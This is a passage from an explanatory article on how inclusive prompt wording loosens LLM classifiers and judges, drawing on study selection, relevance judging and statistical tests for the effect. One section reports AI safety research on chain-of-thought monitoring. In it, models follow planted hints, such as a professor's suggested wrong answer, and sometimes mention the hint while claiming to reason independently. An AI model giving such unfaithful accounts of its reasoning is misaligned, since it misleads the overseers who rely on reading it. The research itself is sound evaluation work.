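| Inclusive, then a perfect reader | 936 | 196 | 98% | 100% |
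| Plain, then a perfect reader | 350 | 180 | 90% | 100% |

If the stages' errors are independent, the second stage accepts the same percentage of each type of document as it would in the full collection. This raises precision to 75%, but recall is slightly lower than with the plain question alone.

If the same model answers both questions, it is more realistic to assume that its errors overlap. A document that gets a yes to the plain question should nearly always get a yes to the inclusive one too, so asking the inclusive question first still leaves the same 350 documents that the plain question would have found by itself.

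An experiment on medical abstracts also suggests that asking the same model again may not help. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (Rahgozar and Mortezaagha, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini screened abstracts from eight drug reviews. When its answer sounded uncertain, the software added another classifier's assessment and asked the model to reconsider. This happened for 22.2% of records, and the model never changed its decision.

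The researchers conclude that current models can't flag their own doubtful cases for rechecking, but they tested only one model and didn't make the second question stricter. A rate of exactly zero is also surprising. The software stored replies under a key that, as described, doesn't include the prompt's text, so it may have reused some first answers instead of querying the model again.

A human second stage is more likely to catch the model's errors, but it takes time. If the reader makes no mistakes, starting with the inclusive question means reading 586 more documents to find 16 more positives, or about 37 documents for each. At two documents a minute, that is nearly five hours of extra work. This might be worthwhile for a medical review that must not miss a study, but not for a company that only wants typical examples of criticism.

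*SESR-Eval* (2025) suggests aiming for recall above 0.95 and precision of around 0.50 when a researcher will check the model's yeses. In the invented collection, the plain question meets only the precision target, and the inclusive question meets only the recall target.

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of software-testing research, used a lenient first stage of this kind. Claude Opus 4.8 screened 2,245 records with an instruction to keep any it was uncertain about, and kept 178. Two people then independently screened 385 records, consisting of those 178 and a sample of the rejections. They found one wrongly rejected study, a borderline case they included only after discussing the full text. Since they checked only about a tenth of the rejections, the model may have missed a few others. Even with the lenient instruction, the model passed few records to the second stage, perhaps because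 most of the collection was clearly off topic.

### Why the usual checks miss the effect

A test set of clear cases can make the inclusive question look better. Suppose the developers try both questions on 100 true positives and 100 clear negatives, and the model answers at the same rates as before. It gets 189 right with the plain question and 196 with the inclusive one, whose precision on this test is 98%. The developers would sensibly choose the inclusive question, but its precision in the full collection would be 21%.

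Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, measured how leaving out borderline cases changes a test's apparent accuracy. They had tested 856 blood samples from one German county for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. To imitate a test set of clear cases, they removed the 241 samples with an intermediate ability to block the virus. Every test they compared then looked better, mainly because its recall rose. The largest gain was nearly 10 percentage points, and one test reached 100%. Removing borderline samples mostly concealed misses in their data, whereas it would conceal false positives in the invented collection.

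In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's exam-marking experiment, a few difficult answers accounted for most of the prompt's effect. All 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning setting gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 answers. Another 47 answers were ambiguous, with fewer than 90% of the combinations agreeing. Changing the level of detail in the prompt changed 17.5% of verdicts on these 47 answers, compared with 2.5% overall. They made up 8% of the set but accounted for more than half of the changes. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers classed answers as ambiguous when the combinations disagreed. Still, a test using only the other 553 answers would have missed most of the prompt's effect.

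Raw agreement can also be misleading when most items are negative. If every plain yes is also an inclusive yes, the two questions give the same answer for 94% of the 10,000 documents, even though the inclusive one produces 2.7 times as many yeses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found the same problem in real LLM judges, whose raw agreement was high partly because they kept giving the most common label, such as "safe".

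Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the invented collection, replacing the plain question with the inclusive one lowers accuracy only from 98.1% to 92.6%, but lowers kappa from 0.65 to 0.32. A judge that always said no would have an accuracy of 98% and a kappa of zero. But the drop in kappa shows up only if the labelled sample includes borderline items.

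Repeating the same prompt doesn't help either, because the model can make the same mistakes each time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested models that judged which of two responses was better. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency across repeated runs. But when given each pair in both orders, it favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. A model that says yes too readily could be just as consistent and return nearly the same 936 documents on every run.

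### When the choice of prompt changes the conclusion

Researchers often use a model's labels to compare groups, so errors in the labels can lead to wrong conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often this happens. They used 18 models and five to seven prompts per task to produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science datasets. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether British Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the one from reference labels.

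| Error | Meaning | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type I** | Finds a significant difference where the reference labels show none | 26% | 26% |
| **Type II** | Misses a significant difference | 32% | 59% |
| **Type S** | Finds a significant difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% |
| **Type M** | Average error in the size of differences found in the right direction | 41% | 77% |

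In the invented examples, finding a difference between two forums with equal true rates would be a Type I error, and ranking Forum B above Forum A would be a Type S error.

In the study, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. This figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the reference labels. Random labels would have given 53%, so the smallest models were barely better than chance. Some of the errors are less serious than they sound, because a tiny change in the labels can make a result gain or lose statistical significance. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

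Baumann and colleagues also looked for combinations of model and prompt that could produce a particular wrong answer. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a significant difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference. For 68.3% of those with a difference, at least one combination reversed its direction. Each task had about 90 to 126 combinations, so it isn't surprising that some gave wrong answers. But this creates a risk that researchers could try several and report only the one that gave the result they wanted.

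In this study's statistical model of the risk, giving examples in the prompt and adding detail together accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation, so the study doesn't show that prompt wording was the main cause of the errors. But these are broad features of a prompt, and the analysis didn't test phrases that change the threshold. The researchers also removed texts that human annotators disagreed on, which probably excluded many of the borderline items such phrases would affect.

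*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026), a smaller study, shows how much a single estimate can change. Three small open models labelled 280 tweets as against abortion, in favour of it or neither. According to the reference labels, 67.5% were against. Each model used four prompts: a neutral one, one that stressed safety and fairness, one that described the model as a text-classification function, and one that asked it to reason before answering.

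| Model | Neutral | Safety | Function | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 27.9% | 25.0% | 28.2% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.9% | 37.1% | 38.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 46.1% | 47.1% | 40.7% |

Mistral's estimate of the share of tweets opposing abortion ranged from 37.1% to 53.9% depending on the prompt, a difference of 47 tweets. Only the reasoning prompt put the share above half, and even that estimate was 13.6 points too low. The same prompt lowered Qwen's estimate. None of the prompts changed what counted as opposition, so these shifts aren't evidence about inclusive wording. Averaging the estimates would also have given too low a figure, because all 12 were too low.

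Changes meant to preserve a prompt's meaning can have effects of a similar size. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a version with restructured clauses gave results that differed from those of the other phrasings by 8 to 28 percentage points. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by only about 3 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

A total can also be correct when many of the labels are wrong. With the neutral prompt, Zephyr labelled 43.0% of 500 other tweets as hate speech, which matched the reference rate. But Kotte reports that it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the rest, which works out at 68 tweets in each case. These errors cancel out in an estimate of how common hate speech is, but a platform using the same labels to remove it would have deleted 68 non-hateful tweets and left 68 hateful ones online.

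## Three screening tasks where the strictness of the test changed the result

Models often select studies for medical reviews, judge search results, and check whether another model has disclosed what influenced its answer. Researchers have compared looser and stricter tests for each task, although they usually changed other things at the same time.

### Selecting studies for medical reviews

A systematic review gathers all the studies that bear on a medical question. Reviewers first screen titles and abstracts, then read the full text of the studies that remain. Keeping an unsuitable study at the first stage means a little more reading, but reviewers rarely reconsider a study they have wrongly rejected. Many researchers therefore make the first test loose on purpose.

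In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) told three models to favour inclusion. If an abstract left a criterion unclear, the model had to assume that the full text might meet it. It could reject a study only if the abstract explicitly contradicted a criterion. The table shows the results summed across five reviews.

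| Model | Eligible studies kept (of 181) | Ineligible studies kept (of 10,638) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 179 | 645 | 98.9% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 176 | 850 | 97.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 148 | 229 | 81.8% | 39.3% |

Under the same rule, Gemini missed two eligible studies and Qwen missed 33. A model still has to decide what is unclear and what is a contradiction, and these models decided differently. Llama was sometimes very lenient. One review required human patients, but Llama accepted a study of hernias in rodents because it "could potentially provide insights relevant to humans". A question with "in any way" encourages the same kind of reasoning.

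For full texts, the researchers reversed the rule, so that missing or unclear information meant rejection. In a review of statins, Gemini kept all 30 eligible studies when screening abstracts, but only 25 to 27 of them when screening full texts. The stricter rule could explain the drop, but so could the longer input, which was thousands of words instead of about 300, or the more specific criteria in the prompt. The researchers ran only the final version of each prompt on the full collections, so the study doesn't show how much the rule contributed.

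An older study reports results from before and after a prompt was loosened. Oami, Okada and Nakada (2024), in *Performance of a Large Language Model in Screening Citations*, used GPT-4 Turbo to screen 16,669 records for a Japanese guideline on sepsis. The human reviewers' final selection was 41 studies across five clinical questions. With the original prompt, the model's pooled recall was 0.75. Combining the answers from three runs of this prompt did not change recall, so most of the misses probably weren't due to chance.

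The researchers read the model's explanations and found that it had applied the criteria strictly, whereas human reviewers tend to keep doubtful abstracts. After they loosened the prompt, recall rose to 0.89 and specificity fell from 0.99 to 0.98. In a collection of this size, a drop of one percentage point in specificity adds about 170 records to read.

The gain might be smaller on new records, because the researchers revised the prompt after seeing its mistakes and then tested it on the same collection. With only 41 studies to find, the confidence intervals for recall also overlap widely (0.43 to 0.92 before the revision, 0.74 to 0.95 after).

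The strictness of the reference labels also affected the measured recall. The human reviewers had kept 252 records at the abstract stage and later rejected most of them. When Oami and colleagues counted all 252 as positives, the original prompt's recall was 0.49 instead of 0.75, although the model's answers were the same.

### What 515 prompts had in common

*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (Adam, Abosabie and colleagues, 2026) compared far more wordings, testing 515 prompts with three open models from 2024 on four published reviews. The models screened titles in some runs and abstracts in others. Across 12,360 runs, recall averaged 83.6% and precision 18.5%. Average specificity was 38.6% in the results table, meaning the models kept about 61% of the ineligible papers. The paper's own abstract gives 36.6%, but only the table's figure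 fits the reported accuracy.

The prompt with the highest recall consisted of the sentence "You are a world-class clinical researcher" followed by instructions on the format of the answer. With this prompt, the models found 98.8% of the eligible papers, but they also accepted 91.3% of the ineligible ones because it gave no criteria for rejecting papers.

At the other end, the researchers looked for the prompt with the best F1-score, which combines precision and recall into one number:

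F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The winning prompt listed the review's criteria, with the instruction to include papers "only if they definitively match". With this prompt, the model kept 72.2% of the eligible papers and 33.9% of the ineligible ones.

The strict phrase seems to explain little of this difference, because the runner-up prompt performed similarly without it. That prompt also listed the criteria, but asked the model to screen for relevance to a meta-analysis (a review that pools results statistically). Its recall was 76.7%, and the model kept 37.8% of the ineligible papers. The prompt with "definitively" had recall 4.5 percentage points lower and a false positive rate 3.9 points lower. The two prompts also differed in other ways, and the results of both varied a lot between runs, so even this small gap may not come from the phrase.

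The criteria probably account for most of the difference from the one-sentence prompt. The next table shows average results by how much information about the review the prompt included. The values of d′ (how well the models told eligible papers from ineligible ones) and c (lower values mean the models said yes more readily) are rough because they come from averages over many different runs.

| Information in the prompt | Recall | False positive rate | d′ | c |
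|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 72.4% | 0.42 | −0.80 |
| That the papers are for a review | 87.1% | 73.1% | 0.52 | −0.87 |
| The review's title | 82.9% | 54.1% | 0.85 | −0.53 |
| The review's criteria | 79.9% | 47.1% | 0.91 | −0.38 |

Adding the criteria made the models stricter, but it also roughly doubled their ability to tell relevant papers from irrelevant ones. That isn't surprising, since a model can't select studies for a review without knowing what the review is about. Adding "at all" to a question gives the model no new information about the topic, so this comparison is a poor guide to the phrase's effect.

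When the models read abstracts instead of titles, recall rose from 80.5% to 86.6%, but the false positive rate also rose, from 53.7% to 69.1%. The models excluded less often when they read abstracts, perhaps because a longer text contains more that looks relevant. This doesn't fit the researchers' suggestion that abstracts give models more grounds for exclusion.

Adam and colleagues also estimated how much time the two extreme prompts would save in a typical 67-week review if no one checked the papers the model rejected. The prompt with the best F1-score would save more than eight weeks but miss 28% of the eligible papers. The prompt with the highest recall would miss about 1% and save only one week.

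### When only the strictness changes

The Cochrane experiment by Sanghera and colleagues comes closer to isolating strictness, because it used five versions of the same prompt with different degrees of bias towards inclusion. Recall differed significantly between the prompts, and the models included more abstracts when the prompt favoured inclusion more strongly. Across models and prompts, precision tended to fall as recall rose (correlation −0.47).

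The researchers then ran each of five models on the full search results, in most cases with the prompt that had given it the best balance of errors on the 800 test abstracts. Recall and the false positive rate in the table are for the full set.

| Model | Prompt's bias towards inclusion | Recall | False positive rate | Precision, 800 abstracts | Precision, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Heavy | 100% | 58.1% | 45.8% | 0.4% |
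| GPT-4o | Extreme | 90.4% | 5.1% | 81.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Heavy | 75.6% | 2.4% | 87.3% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 84.1% | 22.4% | 57.8% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 82.3% | 1.8% | 92.5% | 9.6% |

Precision fell sharply because eligible studies were so rare in the full set, not because the models had become more lenient. Every model's false positive rate was lower on the full set than on the 800 abstracts, and for GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude it was about half as high.

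The same degree of encouragement also affected the models very differently. With the "heavy" prompt, GPT-3.5 kept 58% of the ineligible abstracts and Gemini kept 2%. GPT-4o did best with the "extreme" prompt, while Claude needed no encouragement. A phrase that corrects one model's excessive strictness could make another far too lenient. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the specific figures are weak evidence about current ones.

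The researchers also varied strictness alone by combining the answers of GPT-4o and Claude in two ways. Keeping an abstract if either model answered yes found about 254 of the 271 eligible studies, with about 6,500 false positives. Requiring both models to answer yes found 214, with about 1,700 false positives. Discrimination was almost the same (a d′ of 3.1 and 3.0), but the criterion c rose from 0.03 to 0.69. Both rules used the same answers, so neither wording nor chance can explain the change.

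A rating scale allows a similar comparison with a single model. Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025), in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, had three small models rate how confidently they would include each record, from 0 to 100. The researchers then tested three cut-offs, keeping records that scored at least 25, 50 or 75. In a review about vitamins and COVID-19, recall was between 87.5% and 93.1% at the two lower cut-offs. At 75, recall was between 73.6% and 91.7%, but specificity was highest, above 90% for all three models.

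In a review of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, however, moving the cut-off from 25 to 75 had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. Its recall stayed at 99.7% and its specificity at around 12.7%, because it had rated nearly all the records it kept at 25 as 75 or higher. The best cut-off for this model and review was 97, so a number on the scale, like the word "heavy", has no fixed meaning for a model.

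### Judging whether a passage is relevant

People who build search engines need to know which results are relevant to a query. In the tests run by TREC, a US programme for evaluating search systems, trained assessors grade passages on a four-point scale:

- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query
- 1: it seems related but doesn't answer the query
- 2: it has some answer, perhaps unclear or surrounded by other material
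- 3: it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer

By convention, only a score of 2 or 3 counts as relevant. This is stricter than ordinary speech, where a merely related passage could also be called relevant.

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared four small open models with TREC's assessors on two collections. When the models chose between "relevant" and "non-relevant", they overrated 19% to 45% of the passages and underrated 2% to 11%. On the four-point scale, they overrated 45% to 67%, partly because a longer scale has more ways to rate a passage one step too high.

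To compare the two methods by the same standard, the researchers converted the four-point grades into yes or no, counting 2 and 3 as relevant. They found less overrating than when they had asked for a yes or no directly. One possible reason is that the scale gave the models a grade for passages that were related but useless. With only two options, a model may call such a passage relevant because the ordinary meaning of "relevant" allows it.

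In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi, 2025), Llama-3-8B first graded each passage on four criteria, such as how precisely it answered the query and whether it was on the same subject. In a second prompt, the model combined these grades into an overall label. The label differed from the human one by at least two points for 1,009 of 4,412 passages, and the model was too lenient in 92.2% of these cases.

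This percentage makes the model look more one-sided than it was. People had given a 0 or a 1 to 73% of the passages, and a model can't underrate those by two points. The model overrated by at least two points in 29% of the passages where it could have, and underrated by that much in 7% of the passages where it could have. It still leaned clearly towards leniency, but by about four to one rather than twelve to one.

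When a score of 2 or 3 counted as relevant, the model labelled 60% of the passages relevant and people labelled 27%. The model's recall was 87%, and its false positive rate was 50%.

Inclusive wording in the prompts could have contributed to this. The first prompt reserved a 0 for passages that were "Not relevant at all". Under the second, a passage got a 2 if the model would use "any of the information" in it when writing an answer to the query. Taken literally, that instruction gives a 2 to a passage with one usable detail, even if the passage doesn't answer the query.

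The most common large error fits this explanation. The model gave a 2 to 692 passages that people had rated 0, and Farzi describes such passages as borderline texts that were on topic but omitted important details of the query. However, the study didn't test the prompts without "any" or "at all", so it can't show how many of these errors the wording caused.

Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, compared a basic prompt with a longer one that included "any of the information". The table shows the share of passages that five models labelled relevant, counting only scores of 2 or 3 as relevant. Humans labelled 33% of the passages relevant.

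| Model | Basic prompt | Prompt with "any of the information" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 61% | 71% |
| Command-R+ | 84% | 78% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 53% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 41% |

Four of the five models became more lenient with the longer prompt, but this is weak evidence for the effect of "any". Using any of the information was enough only for a 1, which still counted as not relevant, so the literal meaning of "any" shouldn't have affected the boundary between a 1 and a 2. The longer prompt also asked the model to consider the searcher's intent and the page's trustworthiness, and to imagine writing a report. Any of these changes could have raised the share of pages judged relevant.

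### Errors that matching words can cause

Some false positives in relevance judgements are unrelated to how strict the question is. Alaofi and colleagues noticed that passages models wrongly called relevant often contained words from the query. With the basic prompt, the passages GPT-4 wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

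To test whether the words themselves were responsible, the researchers inserted the query at a random point in passages of 100 random words. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of these passages "perfectly relevant", a score of 3. Under a loose standard, a passage might earn a 1 for mentioning the topic, but no reasonable reading of the scale allows a 3. GPT-4o rarely made this mistake with random words. Most models had more trouble when the researchers inserted the query into real off-topic passages.

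Yu and colleagues separated matching words from matching meaning. They added one sentence to the start of passages that both people and the models had rated irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", there were three versions:

- a sentence that answered the query without using its words, by saying that "orange cyprinids" keep increasing in size
- a sentence that presented the words "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of word grouping
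- the query itself

The question stayed the same, so any change in the label must have come from the added sentence. Most models gave the first version a 1 or a 2. A 2 seems right for a passage with one useful sentence among unrelated ones, though the researchers see the lack of 3s as a failure to recognise relevance.

The second version raised some models' labels even though it contained no information about goldfish. Gemma rated it about as highly as a real answer, while Qwen mostly gave it 0. When the researchers added the query itself, Gemma labelled most of the passages perfectly relevant. Mistral and Qwen were less affected.

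These mistakes matter for diagnosing a lenient judge. If most of its false positives are related passages that don't answer the query, a stricter definition should help. If they are unrelated passages that happen to repeat the query, the judge isn't applying the current definition correctly, and a stricter one may not fix that. In an ordinary collection the two kinds are hard to tell apart, because passages that contain the query words are often slightly relevant too.

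Passage length also influenced the labels, although it was unrelated to the question. When Yu and colleagues shortened passages while keeping their meaning, the models tended to give them lower labels. Expanding passages that had low labels tended to raise those labels. Similarly, screening in the study with 515 prompts was more lenient towards abstracts than titles, although abstracts also contain information that titles lack.

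A stricter threshold wouldn't remove all of the overrating. The researchers also asked the models which of two passages of different quality was better. Swapping the order of the passages reversed the preference for 24% to 45% of the pairs, depending on the model and collection. In those cases the model couldn't reliably tell the better passage from the worse, so moving its threshold would only exchange false positives for misses.

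### Deciding whether reasoning discloses a hint

The third task comes from AI safety research. Developers hope to monitor models by reading the reasoning that the models write before answering, but this works only if the reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. One type, the sycophancy hint, attributed a particular wrong answer to a Stanford professor. Across five types of hint, the 12 models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases.

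Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to these same cases to find out how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

- **Patterns only:** software looked for 38 text patterns, such as a reference to what the professor said. It found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases.
- **Patterns and panel:** a match with a pattern still counted as a yes, but a panel of three models voted on the remaining cases. This raised the rate to 82.6%.
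- **Claude Sonnet 4:** a single model judged every case, and the rate was 69.7%.

The gap is much wider for some hints than for others. The last two columns count the cases where only one of the two classifiers returned "yes".

| Hint | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Only patterns and panel | Only Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the answer (sycophancy) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 |
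| The model gave this answer earlier (consistency) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 |
| Tags in the question contain the answer (metadata) | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 |
| The grading system expects the answer (grader) | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission (unethical) | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 |

Young explains the difference as one between mentioning a hint and depending on it. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. This reasoning passes the loose test because it mentions the hint, but fails the strict one because it doesn't present the hint as a reason for the answer.

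Both tests are defensible, but they measure different things. If a developer wants to know whether a reader could have noticed the hint, a mention is enough. But a mention can even mislead a developer who wants to know whether the model gave an honest account of its reasons. The model in this example had chosen a different answer before it saw the professor's opinion, so its claim to have reached B independently is doubtful.

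The loose standard came mainly from the patterns. According to *Lie to Me*, the panel and Sonnet had the same instruction, which required the reasoning to depend on the hint. But the panel never saw the cases that matched a pattern, so it couldn't overrule those matches. For sycophancy hints, the patterns alone produced a rate of 96.8%, so the panel could add almost nothing.

The panel's overall contribution is harder to determine because some of Young's pattern-only figures must be wrong. The rates for the five hints imply an overall rate of about 82%, not 74.4%. The other two classifiers' rates for each hint are consistent with their overall rates.

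The sycophancy results fit a difference in strictness very well. Reasoning that relies on a hint must also refer to it in some way, so every yes under the strict test should be a yes under the loose one. Only two of the 2,034 cases were exceptions.

For the other hints, there were 720 such exceptions, which a lower threshold can't explain. Some arose because the patterns recognised only particular words. In one example, Sonnet took a remark in the reasoning that an answer fitted "the expected format" as a reference to the tags in the question, but the patterns didn't match it. For grader hints, the classifiers disagreed on 543 cases, or 19%, but most of the disagreements cancelled out, so the two rates differ by only 2.9 points.

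The classifiers differed in method as well as strictness, and Sonnet is a different model from the three on the panel. The panel also read reasoning cut to 4,000 characters. No humans labelled the cases, so we can't tell how many of Sonnet's stricter answers were correct. A cleaner test would give one model the same cases twice, asking first whether the reasoning mentions the hint at all and then whether the reasoning relies on it.

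The choice of classifier also changed which models looked most honest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first out of 12 with patterns and panel (98.9%) but seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, with a wide confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.90 because there were only 12 models.

Lenient labels don't always distort a ranking. When Farzi ranked search systems using the model's overgenerous labels, the order was almost identical to the one based on human labels, with a correlation of 0.99. The extra yeses seem to have helped all the systems about equally.

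In the hint experiment, inclusive wording helped some models much more than others. *Lie to Me* reports that Sonnet found an acknowledgement in 96.4% of Qwen3.5-27B's cases with grader hints, but in only 24.2% of those with sycophancy hints. Qwen apparently often mentioned the professor from the sycophancy hint and then argued for the answer on other grounds, so a test that accepted any mention could raise its score the most.

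## How to detect the effect in a working prompt

You can measure the effect of "at all" by asking the model about the same items with and without the phrase. This comparison takes little work and needs no reference labels, but finding out why the answers changed takes more work.

### Running both wordings on the same items

The basic test has five steps:

1. Choose a few hundred items, about half of them borderline.
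2. Ask both the plain question and the inclusive question about every item, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.
3. Run each prompt at least twice.
4. Count the items that changed from no to yes, and those that changed from yes to no.
5. Check whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain.

The sample needs extra borderline documents because a random sample may contain too few of them. In the invented collection of 10,000 documents, a random sample of 400 would contain about 32 borderline documents, and the inclusive question would change the answer to yes for about 19 of them. If the sample contained 200 borderline documents, about 120 answers would change.

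People can pick out the borderline items, or a different model can rate every item from 0 to 100. The answers to the plain question are a bad way to choose them, because if the sample contained only items that had received a no, any change would be towards yes, even for a model that answered at random.

Each question should go into a new conversation, since earlier exchanges can shift a model's threshold. If repeated runs of the same item disagree, the tester can use the most common answer. Counting every repeat as a separate item would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

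### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the items whose answer changed. If b items changed from no to yes and c items from yes to no, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose 30 of 400 items changed to yes and 6 changed to no. The statistic is (30 − 6)² / 36 = 16. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a value this high would occur about once in 16,000 tests. The usual cut-off for statistical significance is 3.84, which the statistic would exceed by chance once in 20 tests.

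If fewer than about 25 answers change, it is safer to calculate the probability exactly, treating each change as a coin toss. Five changes, all towards yes, would not be enough to show a bias, because five tosses all land the same way one time in 16.

The test doesn't measure the size of the effect in the full collection. The raw shift in the example is 24 items out of 400, or 6 percentage points, but half of the sample was borderline. Suppose 28 of the changes to yes and 4 of the changes to no were among the 200 borderline items. The net shift is 12 percentage points for borderline items and zero for the rest. If 8% of the full collection is borderline, its positive rate would rise by about one percentage point.

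*Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) uses McNemar's test to compare prompts for classifying text messages, because the test compares answers to the same items, so differences in difficulty can't distort the result. However, the paper counts changes in whether the answer was correct, which can hide a change in threshold. Suppose a looser prompt fixes ten misses and creates ten false positives. The number of correct answers stays the same, so the test finds no difference. Running the test on the yes/no labels instead would show 20 changes to yes and none to no.

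### Measuring the noise floor

A significant result shows that the answers moved mainly in one direction, but a rewording with the same meaning could also have moved them. The shift therefore has to be compared with the noise floor, which is how much the labels change when the prompt is rerun as is or reworded without changing its meaning.

Finding out whether a model's answers depend on the wording of a prompt requires testing several wordings. Repeating one prompt measures only the randomness in how the model generates its answers, as Zhu (2026) points out in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*.

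Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how much 25 judges' answers changed between wordings and between repeats of the same wording. Each judge assessed every item four times, twice with each of two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The researchers then subtracted each judge's agreement between repeats of the same wording from its agreement across the two wordings.

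The rewording lowered agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points when the judges assessed whether statements were true. The loss ranged from 1.2 points for Gemma 4 31B to 14.0 for Magistral Small. The average loss was 4.5 points when judges chose the better of two responses and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. It was 18.1 points when they rated the coherence of summaries from one to five, but fell to 7.4 when the researchers reduced those ratings to "high" or "low".

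These averages exclude results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. Such a judge has less agreement to lose, so the subtraction can make it look insensitive to wording. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with itself on every statement when the researchers queried it directly, and on 95.6% across wordings. When they ran it through agent software that sent 50 items at a time, these figures fell to 91.0% and 90.0%. The measured loss shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0, although the answers had become less stable. A test should therefore use the same software and settings as the pipeline.

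The subtraction also makes shifts on uncertain items look small. If the chance of a yes is p under one wording and q under the other, the expected loss of agreement works out as:

(p − q)²

For screening, it is more useful to compare changes in the positive rate than changes in agreement. Raising the chance of a yes from 40% to 60% lowers agreement by only 4 points but raises the expected positive rate by 20 points. A drop in agreement also doesn't show whether the new wording produced more yeses or fewer.

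One way to detect the effect is to write six versions of the plain question and add "at all" to each. The difference within each pair shows the effect of the phrase, which can be compared with how much the answers vary among the six plain versions through ordinary rewording. If the phrase had no effect, all six pairs would shift towards yes in only about one test in 64. Comparing six plain versions with a single inclusive one gives much weaker evidence, because the inclusive version would have a one in seven chance of having the highest positive rate even if "at all" did nothing.

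Running 12 prompts twice on each of 400 items requires 9,600 answers from the model. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends three to five wordings and 20 runs of each for tasks with a single label. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and 20 runs make sense when it is high. At a temperature of zero, a third of the judge and task combinations that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested gave the same answer at least 99% of the time. For models that stable, extra wordings are more useful than extra runs.

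The hard part is writing versions with the same threshold. "Does this message contain criticism of the product?" may already be looser than "Does this message criticise the product?" because one mild remark is enough for a message to contain criticism. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that their paired wordings could differ in this way, and they didn't have the pairs independently checked for equivalence. If the supposedly equal versions differ in strictness, the noise floor will be too high and could hide a real effect of "at all".

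It also helps to include a version with a few extra words that don't affect the threshold, such as "Does this message from a customer criticise the product?" In the experiment by Weng and colleagues, irrelevant additions to a safety policy changed some verdicts, mostly in one direction.

### Why studies of rewording disagree

Published studies differ widely on how much rewording matters. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models five wordings of each evaluation prompt and found far less agreement across wordings than across repeats of the same wording. Çelebi and Penczynski changed the format and wording of their instructions and found that GPT 5.4 was largely unaffected. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, attribute much of the sensitivity to prompts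 that barely describe the task.

| Study | What the models judged | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Whether statements were true | Loss of agreement beyond repeats | 5.7 points |
| Subasic and colleagues | Yes/no questions about replies in conversations | Agreement corrected for chance (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.26 to 0.39, compared with 0.89 for repeats |
| Çelebi and Penczynski | Messages from economics experiments | Change in accuracy after paraphrasing, without worked examples | Less than 1 point |
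| Pecher and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | Spread in accuracy across ten prompts | 2 to 3 points with clear instructions, 20 to 30 with minimal ones |
| *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation* | Which of two business plans was more likely to succeed | Change in the model's choice | 8 to 28 points after restructuring clauses |

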